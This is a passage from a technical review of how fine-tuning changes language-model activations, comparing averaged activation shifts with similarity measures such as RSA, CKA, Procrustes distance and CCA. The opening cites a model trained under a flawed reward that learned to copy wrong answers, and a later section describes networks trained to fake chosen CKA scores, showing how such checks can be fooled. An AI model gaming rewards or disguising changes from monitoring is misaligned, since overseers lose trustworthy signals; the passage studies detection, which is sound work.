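A second small, informal study found an even larger effect of position. It used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic, with a flawed reward function that rewarded copying a wrong answer from the prompt. A probe on activations averaged over the generated tokens detected copying with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.565 at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

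### How much of a change lies along one direction

The same informal study also trained the small Qwen model on arithmetic without the flaw, and compared its activations on identical correct solutions before and after training. The weights changed by only about 0.03%, but the activations in the last layer changed by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size changed the activations in the deep layers by roughly a hundredth as much.

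In the early and middle layers, one direction accounted for about 40 to 50% of the activation change, and five directions accounted for 60 to 77%. That is concentrated for a space with hundreds of dimensions. But an average can still miss a change along one direction, as in the ±δ case.

If the calculation behind the 40 to 50% figure includes the mean change, the figure is an upper limit on the share of the change that an average can detect, because the best single direction captures at least as much squared movement as the direction of *m*, which captures at least |*m*|². If the calculation first subtracts the mean, as principal component analysis normally does, the figure describes only the part that an average misses. The figure does not show in either case that an average would detect half the change.

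Nghiem and colleagues report a higher figure, with one axis explaining 78.6% of the variance in trait drift, but they measured variance across training runs. Each of their 48 data points is the average drift of a whole run, reduced to seven numbers. The result shows that different runs shift the average along similar axes, but it can't show whether the inputs within a run move together, because averaging removes the differences between them.

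Another informal comparison addresses that question more directly. It averaged activations for each of 48 to 200 roles that a model can play, such as its default assistant, before and after narrow fine-tuning. One shift common to all the roles accounted for most of the movement, including in a control model that stayed aligned. The rest, which an average across roles would discard, was more than noise, since its main direction accounted for 17 to 54% of it, compared with 1 to 3% for a random equivalent.

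### Where an average is a good choice

Averaged activations suit fine-tunes whose examples all share a topic or style, especially when no other data is mixed in. For these fine-tunes, the Activation Difference Lens can identify the topic without labels. Averages also suit a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same model by the same method and has labelled examples of the outcome to watch for, as in trait-space monitoring.

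Averaged activations are a poor choice as the only check on broad chat training or on narrow fine-tuning where the data is mixed with ordinary text. There is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for reinforcement learning. In all these cases, a large average shift is worth investigating, but a small one doesn't rule out a large change.

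## How similarity measures work and where they fail

Similarity measures compare a whole activation table X from the base model with a table Y from the fine-tuned model. They keep the inputs separate, so they can detect changes that cancel out in an average. The best known include representational similarity analysis (RSA), linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Researchers mostly use them to compare separately trained networks, or networks with brains, where the units have no natural matching. Each measure is therefore designed to ignore some differences, but fine-tuning can produce those differences.

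### Four procedures

A two-unit layer and four prompts are enough to illustrate the calculations. In the base model, the activations for prompts 1 to 4 are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their average is (0, 0).

RSA computes the distance between every pair of rows in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation of |xᵢ − xⱼ| with |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs of inputs

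Four prompts give six distances. Prompts 1 and 2 are 2 apart, as are prompts 3 and 4, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the whole table keeps these Euclidean (straight-line) distances in proportion, so the correlation between the old and new distances stays at 1. A shift does affect another common distance measure, 1 minus the correlation between two rows, because adding the same large vector to every row usually makes all the rows correlate strongly.

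Linear CKA starts by subtracting each column's average, then computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, XᵀX contains the covariances between the base model's units, and YᵀX contains the covariances between one model's units and the other's. The numerator has a second reading. Multiplying each pair of inputs' inner product in X by their inner product in Y, and adding up the results, gives the same number. CKA therefore compares relations between inputs, as RSA does, and it runs from 0 to 1.

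Procrustes distance also starts from centred tables, which researchers usually scale so that each has a total squared length of 1. It then looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close as possible to Y:

d² = smallest ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. The squared distance ranges from 0, when a rotation or reflection makes the scaled tables match exactly, to 2.

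CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y whose correlation across the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until no more pairs can be found. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original activations. Applying an invertible linear map, meaning a linear change that another linear change can reverse, doesn't change plain CCA's correlations, because the weights can undo any such stretching or mixing of units.

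| Measure | Shift | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Networks of different width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance) | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Reacts | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Reacts | Yes |
| Procrustes (scaled) | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Reacts | Yes, after adding columns of zeros to the narrower table |
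| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. CCA ignores any invertible linear map, on the grounds that the next layer's weights can undo it and leave the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* counters that such maps affect training. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar directions of large variation, so the relative amount of variation along each direction carries information that CCA discards.

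Even ignoring rotations can be a mistake. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the embeddings would destroy the meaning of their axes. A frozen probe also gives a direction a fixed meaning.

### The four prompts after four changes

Suppose fine-tuning makes one of four changes to the prompts' activations. It adds (3, 0) to all of them, rotates them 90° anticlockwise, doubles unit 1, or swaps the positions of prompts 1 and 3. A frozen probe reads unit 1 and answers positive when the value is above 0.

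| Change | Average moves by | RSA | CKA | Procrustes d² | CCA | Unit 1 for prompts 1 to 4 | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | Prompt 1 |
| Shift by (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | All four |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | Prompt 4 |
| Doubling of unit 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 1 | 2, −2, 0, 0 | Prompt 1 |
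| Exchange of 1 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0, −1, 1, 0 | Prompt 3 |

The average detects the shift, but none of the four similarity measures does. Neither the average nor any of the similarity measures detects the rotation, even though the probe now gives the same score to prompts 1 and 2, which previously had the highest and lowest scores. A CKA of 1 therefore does not guarantee that a frozen probe still works.

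Doubling unit 1 has the opposite effect. The probe's answers stay the same, but three of the similarity measures detect a change. For CKA, XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 8 and 2, and YᵀX has 4 and 2, with zeros elsewhere, so the score is 20 / (2.83 × 8.25), or 0.86. RSA with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation falls further, to 0.53, because doubling reorders the distances. Prompts 3 and 4 were tied for furthest apart and are now the closest pair. With a rank correlation, the RSA score would be 0. An RSA value is therefore hard to interpret unless the choice of distance and correlation is reported with it.

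Averages cannot detect the exchange, but every similarity measure detects it. CCA's 0.5 is the average of a perfect correlation and a correlation of zero. The perfect correlation comes from the sum of the two units, which the exchange leaves unchanged for every prompt. The zero comes from their difference, which after the exchange is unrelated to what it was before.

There is no need to discard the shift and the rotation when the two models started with the same units. Procrustes distance divides the variance term in the earlier split of the average squared movement into two parts:

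average |Δ|² = |average Δ|² + part that a rotation or reflection removes + remainder

The remainder is the Procrustes d² of the centred but unscaled tables, divided by the number of inputs. The shift produces a squared movement of 9, all in the first part, and the rotation produces 2, all in the second part. Doubling unit 1 produces 0.5 and the exchange produces 1, both entirely in the remainder. Reporting all three parts would reveal each of the four changes and show which ones do not affect a measure like CKA.

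### How many inputs a comparison needs

CCA fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps then gives the same score to every table of full rank, because for any two such tables, some invertible matrix turns one into the other. With 1,000 prompts and a layer of 4,096 units, CCA would give perfect correlations even between two tables of random numbers.

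Adding prompts reduces chance correlations in CCA only slowly. For two unrelated tables of random noise, each with *p* units and *n* prompts, the average squared correlation is about *p*/(*n* − 1), which is still 0.41 with 4,096 units and 10,000 prompts.

CKA has a milder form of the same problem, and its severity depends on how many directions the activations use. The usual estimate is the participation ratio, *k* = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), where the λ are the variances along the table's principal components. If all directions vary equally, *k* is the number of units, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, *k* is close to 1. Two unrelated tables on *n* inputs have an expected CKA of about *k*/(*n* + *k*). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 if *k* is 100, but 0.80 if all 4,096 units vary independently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* mentions an unbiased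 estimator for the quantities in the formula, which removes most of this inflation. Procrustes distance also needs enough inputs, since a rotation in thousands of dimensions can remove much of the difference between two small samples.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between pairs of image models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow radial basis function (RBF) kernel still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. The RBF kernel replaces the inner product and falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. A narrow kernel counts only the nearest inputs, so a few images can have more influence on the score.

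### Checking the measures against behaviour

The toy example shows what the measures ignore, but not how well they track differences that matter in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA on BERT, an early transformer language model, and on small image networks.

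The first test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, including the first and last. CKA did better, placing the two layer 7s closer to each other than to layer 4 or 10 of their own models. Procrustes distance could distinguish a change of layer from a change of seed only for layers four or five apart.

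In the second test, the researchers deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and counted how many they had to delete before a measure gave a larger difference than the one between two seeds. After each deletion, they retrained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews, which showed how much useful information was lost. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

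| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA squares the variances of the principal components, so the components with the largest variances dominate the score. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a hundred others have a standard deviation of 1 each, so that the hundred small directions together hold half of the total variance. If all hundred are deleted, the CKA between the original and edited representations is still 0.995, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.59. Fine-tuning that changes many weak directions but leaves a few strong ones intact could therefore leave CKA close to 1.

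Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into benchmarks. For each one, they chose the best-performing representation as a reference and correlated the other representations' distances from it with their losses of accuracy. A perfect score is 1, but even a good similarity measure should score well below that, because no single measure of behaviour can capture every difference between networks.

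| What varies between the language models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
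| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Procrustes distance has the best average score, although it does not rank first in most rows. It is usually close to the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each fall further behind in at least one row. On image networks, Procrustes and CKA scored almost the same (0.303 and 0.307), and the researchers could not compute PWCCA because the layers had more units than there were images.

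The row for fine-tuning seeds is the most relevant to comparing fine-tuned models. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned on the same task, whose accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected part of this variation from activations on ordinary sentences. But when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, none of the measures predicted accuracy well. These results come from models with at most 12 layers of 768 units, so they are better evidence of how the measures work than of how the measures rank on current language models.

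### Moving a few inputs

CKA can also report a large change when very little has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a centred table, left a fraction *f* of its rows in place and moved all the others by the same vector. As that vector grows, CKA between the original and the altered table approaches

*f*/(1 − *f*) × |average of the unmoved rows|² / average |x|² × √*k*

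where *k* is the participation ratio. The direction of the move does not matter. In the four-prompt example, moving prompt 1 far enough away brings CKA down to 0.47 and RSA down to 0, even though the other three prompts stay where they were.

With more inputs, a single outlier can lower CKA far more. In a set of 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 100, if one input of typical length moves farther and farther away, CKA approaches about 0.001. That score indicates almost no similarity, even though the two tables agree on the other 9,999 inputs. Davari and colleagues confirmed with activations from an image network that the outlier has to move very far for this to happen.

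A shorter move is enough to lower CKA when a group of inputs moves together. In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 points in each of two neighbouring cubes with 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, but linear CKA and RBF CKA with a wide kernel both soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel avoided the drop, but they found that it picked up only very local and possibly trivial relations.

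They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a network that sorts images into ten classes, moving one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, but the same linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both tables. This result is the reverse of the four-prompt example, where CKA stayed at 1 after the rotation and the frozen probe failed.

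Fine-tuning that shifts a model's activations on only one topic would move a group of inputs in this way. Suppose the base activations vary equally along 100 directions, and fine-tuning moves a random 2% of inputs by a common vector three times as long as a typical activation. CKA drops to about 0.47. If the vector is only as long as a typical activation, CKA stays at 0.96. In both cases the average over all inputs moves by 2% of the vector's length, so CKA detects the large shift better than a comparison of average activations does. But CKA is a poor measure of how many inputs have changed.

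Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values while keeping their original outputs. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Making CKA high between all its layers lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and making it as low as possible lowered accuracy by 0.5. Other networks were trained so that their CKA maps, which show the similarity between every pair of layers, looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin. These networks had accuracies of at least 85.3%. The researchers found that training had raised one network's CKA by pushing part of a single class away from the rest.

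Such manipulation matters most when someone has a reason to disguise a change. Davari and colleagues say that ordinary applications may never encounter some of these transformations. They found a more common problem when they compared a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA was high between the early layers of all three, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful. One likely reason is that similar images produce similar activations in almost any early layer, whatever the network has learned. A high CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version can likewise reflect similarities among the prompts more than similarity between the models.

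*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) returned to the outlier problem with a test modelled on Davari's, using 1,000 artificial points and 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. The test moved 2% of the points by increasing amounts and counted a measure as reliable only if it stayed close to 1. The paper recommends measures that use only the order of distances. However far the outliers move, their effect on these measures stays within a limit that depends on how many points have moved.

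Measures that use only the order of distances also miss some real differences. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two tables can agree on the order of every distance, and so on every input's nearest neighbours, and still have a CKA below 1. This happens when one table stretches long distances more than short ones. Their nearest-neighbour overlap would then be perfect. Whether the difference matters depends on what the comparison is for. A search engine that returns the nearest documents would behave identically with either table, but a system that flags inputs beyond a fixed distance would not.

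### A benchmark with 24 measures

A wider test supports the view that no measure is best everywhere. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Six tests each supplied an independent reason for calling two representations similar or different:

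- **Accuracy.** Networks trained with different seeds should look less alike if their accuracies differ more.
- **Predictions.** The same should hold if they disagree more on individual inputs.
- **Random labels.** Networks trained on true labels should look different from networks trained to memorise random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** Networks should look different if their training data contained more or fewer giveaway clues to the answer.
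- **Augmentation.** Networks should look different if they trained on more or less heavily altered copies of the data.
- **Layer order.** Layers close together in a network should look more alike than distant ones.

CKA ranked first of the 24 measures across all the language tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that appear in both tables. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, while RSA did not stand out in any domain.

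CKA ranks first, but the detailed results for BERT models that classify film reviews are more mixed. The accuracy, prediction and layer rows show rank correlations. The other three rows show how well the scores separate pairs of networks with the same training from pairs with different training. Higher values are better in every row.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
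| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly, but it tended to give higher similarity scores to networks whose predictions disagreed more. None of the five measures reliably identified which networks differed in accuracy. Jaccard similarity was the best of the five at finding shortcuts but among the weakest at separating true from random labels.

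A small change in preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. Klabunde and colleagues included a version of Procrustes distance that differs from the standard one only in skipping the scaling step. It scored 0.86 on the random-label test, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. The overall size of the activations, which the standard version discards, evidently helped to distinguish these networks.

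The benchmark's language models include SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), BERT and a smaller relative of BERT. All were fine-tuned, but the benchmark compares fine-tuned models with one another, and most of its tests use only the last hidden layer. Its ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing a measure, but it does not show which measure best detects differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version in the middle layers. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and relating each result to what that measure responds to. Some recent work on fine-tuned language models does this. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines Procrustes distance, CKA and a comparison of inner products.

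### Comparing sensitivity to input changes

All the measures so far compare where inputs land in activation space. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) proposes comparing how the activations respond when the inputs change slightly. Two networks could arrange a set of images the same way but rely on different details of them, and slightly changing those details would reveal the difference.

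The method uses the Jacobian J(x), a table of how fast each unit changes as input x changes in each possible direction. If the input moves a small distance ε in direction *v*, the squared change in the activations is approximately

ε² × *v*ᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) *v*

The researchers choose a set of *K* input directions, compute JᵀJ for those directions at every input and average the results. This gives each network a *K*-by-*K* matrix G that describes its average sensitivity. To compare two networks, they find the ratios between the two matrices along a matched set of directions, take the logarithm of each ratio, and compute

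score = exp(−root mean square of the logarithms)

The score is 1 if the matrices are identical. Doubling every activation quadruples G and gives a score of 0.25, so this measure depends on scale. A second version compares only the relative sensitivity of directions, so it ignores scale.

Moving a group of inputs by a fixed vector, as Davari and colleagues did, or shifting all inputs together does not change the score, because adding a constant does not change how activations respond to the input. Rotating the activations also leaves the score unchanged, because JᵀJ stays the same. A frozen probe could therefore fail without any change in this score either. The score can also miss changes because it averages JᵀJ over inputs. Squaring prevents positive and negative responses from cancelling, but if one input becomes more sensitive in some direction and another becomes equally less sensitive,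 G stays the same.

As a basic check, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to match corresponding layers across small image networks they had trained independently. Each network had eight layers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 94.4% |
| RBF CKA | 94.0% |
| Sensitivity, 768 principal directions of the images | 93.8% |
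| Sensitivity, 768 random directions | 85.1% |
| Sensitivity, 16 random directions | 71.7% |
| Procrustes | 66.0% |
| CCA | 12.5% |

The new measure performs almost as well as CKA here. The comparison used 1,024 images, and CCA performed at chance level, as the theorem about width predicts for layers with more than 1,024 units.

The method is more distinctive as a way of finding what separates two groups of networks. It calculates which input directions one group is more sensitive to and turns them into smooth image distortions. In tests on held-out images and networks, these distortions gave a separation score of 1.10 for two different architectures, compared with 0.43 for the best of three kinds of control distortion.

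The same approach separated normally trained networks from networks of the same architecture trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Comparing normal training with three methods of resistant training gave scores of 0.99, 1.14 and 1.22. Comparing two of the resistant methods with each other gave only 0.28, so the distortions are not equally sensitive to every difference in training. The experiment used other distortions as controls, so it shows that the method can find such differences, but not that CKA would miss them.

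Recordings from the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns allow a direct comparison between the sensitivity measure and CKA. The task was to identify which of six visual areas a recording came from by matching it to recordings from other animals. A version of the sensitivity measure that accounts for noise in the neurons was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% for guessing. CKA was slightly better at identifying a recording's depth within one area, by 48.3% to 46.6%. Leaving the orientation of the stripes out of the input directions raised the sensitivity measure's accuracy on the six areas to 50.0%, so a poor choice of directions can hide a difference that the method would otherwise find.

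Applying this to fine-tuned language models would take further work. The position, spacing and angle of stripes can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate tokens, so researchers would have to make small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens. Many such changes correspond to no text. Researchers would also have to decide in advance which directions matter, which is difficult when the purpose is to discover what fine-tuning has changed.

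## What similarity measures find after fine-tuning in different networks

A fine-tuned network has the same layers and units as its base model, so researchers can run the same inputs through both and compare their activations layer by layer. In most networks, fine-tuning changes the activations little near the input and much more near the output. Experiments since 2020 have tested how widely this pattern holds, what causes it, and whether the size of the change indicates what the model has gained or lost.

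### BERT and its relatives

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) used RSA to compare a 12-layer BERT with versions fine-tuned on three tasks. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the words in a passage that answer a question (SQuAD), and identifying which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically (dependency parsing). The researchers compared the activations of 5,000 random tokens, using cosine similarity instead of distance.

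On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model still had an RSA score of 0.84 against the base model at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The dependency parsing model began to change earlier, at layers 4 and 5. Results from freezing the lower layers during training were consistent with these differences. Training roughly the last two layers was enough for MNLI, while SQuAD scores fell clearly when three layers or fewer could change, and parsing scores fell with even fewer layers frozen. The MNLI and SQuAD models differed from the base model much more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia.

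Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, extended the comparison to twelve tasks and three relatives of BERT. They used CKA on the classifier token, the special token whose last activation goes to the output layer. After fine-tuning, the early layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT resembled those of the base model. The late layers resembled one another but no layer of the base model. A model with such similar late layers should be able to do without some of them, and removing the top four layers of a RoBERTa trained on Yelp reviews lowered its score only from 96.1 to 95.5.

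ELECTRA's late layers, by contrast, differed from one another, and removing almost any of them without retraining ruined its performance. Phang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause, because ELECTRA learns to spot replaced words, while the other two models learn to fill in missing ones.

A layer can change a great deal during fine-tuning and still keep much of its layout. Zhou and Srikumar found that in BERT's higher layers, the distances between label clusters stayed correlated with the original distances at above 0.5. They also found that the centres of part-of-speech clusters moved a short distance in layer 2, mostly in a few shared directions, but several times as far in layer 12 and in many directions. Averaging the change over inputs would therefore probably capture a larger share of it in the lower layers, where it is small, than in the top layers, where it is large.

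The choice of labels for fine-tuning also affects how distances change. Training BERT to classify the functions of prepositions moved all 40 function labels further from their nearest neighbours, by 5.29 on average. Training it to tag parts of speech, where all prepositions share one tag, moved all 40 closer, by 1.68 on average.

Later work confirmed that changes from fine-tuning are concentrated near the output in larger models and in networks other than transformers. It gave less support to the idea that late layers change most because they hold task-specific information. Merchant and colleagues had already noted a simpler possibility, that the layers nearest the output change most because they receive the strongest training signal.

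### 240 fine-tuning runs

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested that possibility with 240 training runs on 15 models. Most runs used nine small models with 110 to 350 million parameters. Three were encoders, which read a whole text at once (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa), and four were decoders, which read from left to right (GPT-2 medium, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen). The other two were Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, both of which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Six larger OPT and Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, served as a check.

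All the training text came from Wikipedia, but the objectives differed. Some runs continued ordinary language modelling, and others trained the model to fill in masked spans. SimCSE trains a model to produce similar activations for two noisy copies of a sentence and dissimilar activations for different sentences. Barlow Twins also trains for similar activations across two versions of an input, but it penalises redundancy between units. The BERT models had a fifth objective, predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document.

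To measure change, Billa ran 290 short mathematical and relational texts through each model before and after training. He averaged the representations over tokens to get a table with one row per text. He compared the before and after tables at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through the network, using 1 minus CKA and Procrustes distance on centred and scaled tables. For each run, he fitted a straight line to the seven values, whose slope is positive if change increases towards the output.

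The slope depends on both where a network changes and how much it changes. If only the last layer changes, by a Procrustes distance of Δ, the slope is 0.63Δ. Doubling the change at every depth doubles the slope, even though the change is no more concentrated near the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods. The exception, CodeGen with Barlow Twins and frozen normalisation layers, had a slope of −0.03. A positive slope was likely by design in 76 of the runs, because Billa froze the lower half of the network in 38 and used lower learning rates for layers nearer the input in another 38. Without those, 113 of 114 slopes are still positive. All 12 standard runs on the larger models also had positive slopes, although the models above 1.4 billion parameters were trained only with LoRA.

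The networks differed more in how concentrated the change was. The next table gives the last layer's share of the total change in CKA across the seven depths, averaged over objectives and standard training methods.

| Network | Type | Share in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Decoder, sequential blocks | 100% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder, sequential blocks | 98% |
| Mamba-130m | State-space model | 69% |
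| RWKV-169m | Recurrent network | 57% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 57% |
| CodeGen-350M | Decoder, parallel blocks | 56% |
| Pythia-160m | Decoder, parallel blocks | 47% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 37% |

A transformer block has an attention step and a feed-forward step. OPT and GPT-2 use sequential blocks, where the feed-forward step works on the result of the attention step. Pythia and CodeGen use parallel blocks, where both steps take the same residual stream as input and the block adds their outputs together.

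The figures for OPT and GPT-2 need some caution, because a few very strong directions can keep CKA near 1 even when other directions change. OPT's 100% means that CKA detected almost no change before the last layer, but the earlier layers may still have changed.

To try to predict the slope before training, Billa also measured how differently each objective would push the last layer's activations compared with the pretraining objective. In eight of the nine small models, objectives that differed more tended to produce steeper slopes. But these objectives may simply change the whole network more, which would also make the slope steeper. BERT-base had its steepest slope, 1.09, on next-sentence prediction. This seems to be because the pretrained output layer predicted "next sentence" for 88% of inputs when only half were, so training had a large and consistent error to correct.

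### Equal weight changes in every layer

To separate the effect of stronger updates from other causes, Billa rescaled the weight change in each layer after every training step so that

size of the layer's weight change / size of its weights = 0.001

The rescaling keeps the direction of each update and removes differences between layers in relative update size. He applied it to five of the small transformers. Each cell below gives the Procrustes slope under standard training and then under the control.

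| Model | Language modelling | Span filling | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (sequential) | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m (sequential) | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium (sequential) | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m (parallel) | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
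| CodeGen-350M (parallel) | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were on SimCSE. Among the parallel models, CodeGen kept about half its slope on language modelling and span filling, and Pythia kept almost none. Billa counts Pythia's slope of 0.018 as a collapse in one tally and as survival in another, so the parallel models kept the pattern in either two or three cases, depending on the tally.

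SimCSE and Barlow Twins give the early layers of decoders almost no training signal. The control enlarges those tiny updates until they match the updates elsewhere, so the early layers move mostly at random. The negative slopes may come from noise the control added, so they are poor evidence of where these objectives would naturally change a network.

The contrast between block types did not last at larger sizes. On language modelling, the controlled slope fell from 0.296 in OPT-125m to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, but rose from 0.000 in Pythia-160m to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. The parallel model, Pythia, therefore has the steeper slope at the larger size, although Billa describes the gap as narrowing. The models also differ in their training data and tokenisers, so attributing the small-model result to block design would require comparing networks that differ only in that design.

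A positive slope under the control could also arise because each layer works on the output of the layers below it. A weight change in layer 3 also alters the activations in layers 4 to 12, so equal weight changes at every depth could add up to larger activation changes near the output. The pattern in BERT, OPT and GPT-2 persists under the control, so larger updates in late layers can't fully explain it, but this doesn't show that late layers have a special role.

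### Instruction tuning

None of the 240 runs taught a model to follow instructions, the usual purpose of SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the public base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study used these families because their SFT versions had no later preference training that could confuse the comparison. For each of seven test sets, it averaged the activations over tokens for 1,000 examples.

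In OLMo2-32B, the change was again greatest near the output, as measured by both CKA and the distance between the two versions' average activations. CKA between the versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers.

The raw distance exaggerates the contrast if late activations are already larger. Zhao and colleagues found that the activation table's largest singular value rises steeply in the last fifth of the layers, in both base and SFT models, so the same relative shift would produce a larger raw distance there. A uniform increase in size doesn't affect CKA, so it can't explain the fall in CKA. However, the late activations also collapse onto fewer directions, so CKA there depends mostly on how those directions changed.

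The researchers also computed statistics for each model separately, such as the effective number of directions its activations use. These statistics were almost identical for the base and SFT models at every depth. They don't track individual inputs, so they can miss much of the change.

The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each network into five segments and trained selected segments with LoRA, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training one inner segment of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training all the layers. Training only the top segment of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all the layers. On a different test with OLMo2-13B, this time divided into ten segments, accuracy was highest for the fifth segment (47.7%) and lowest for the last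 (38.2%).

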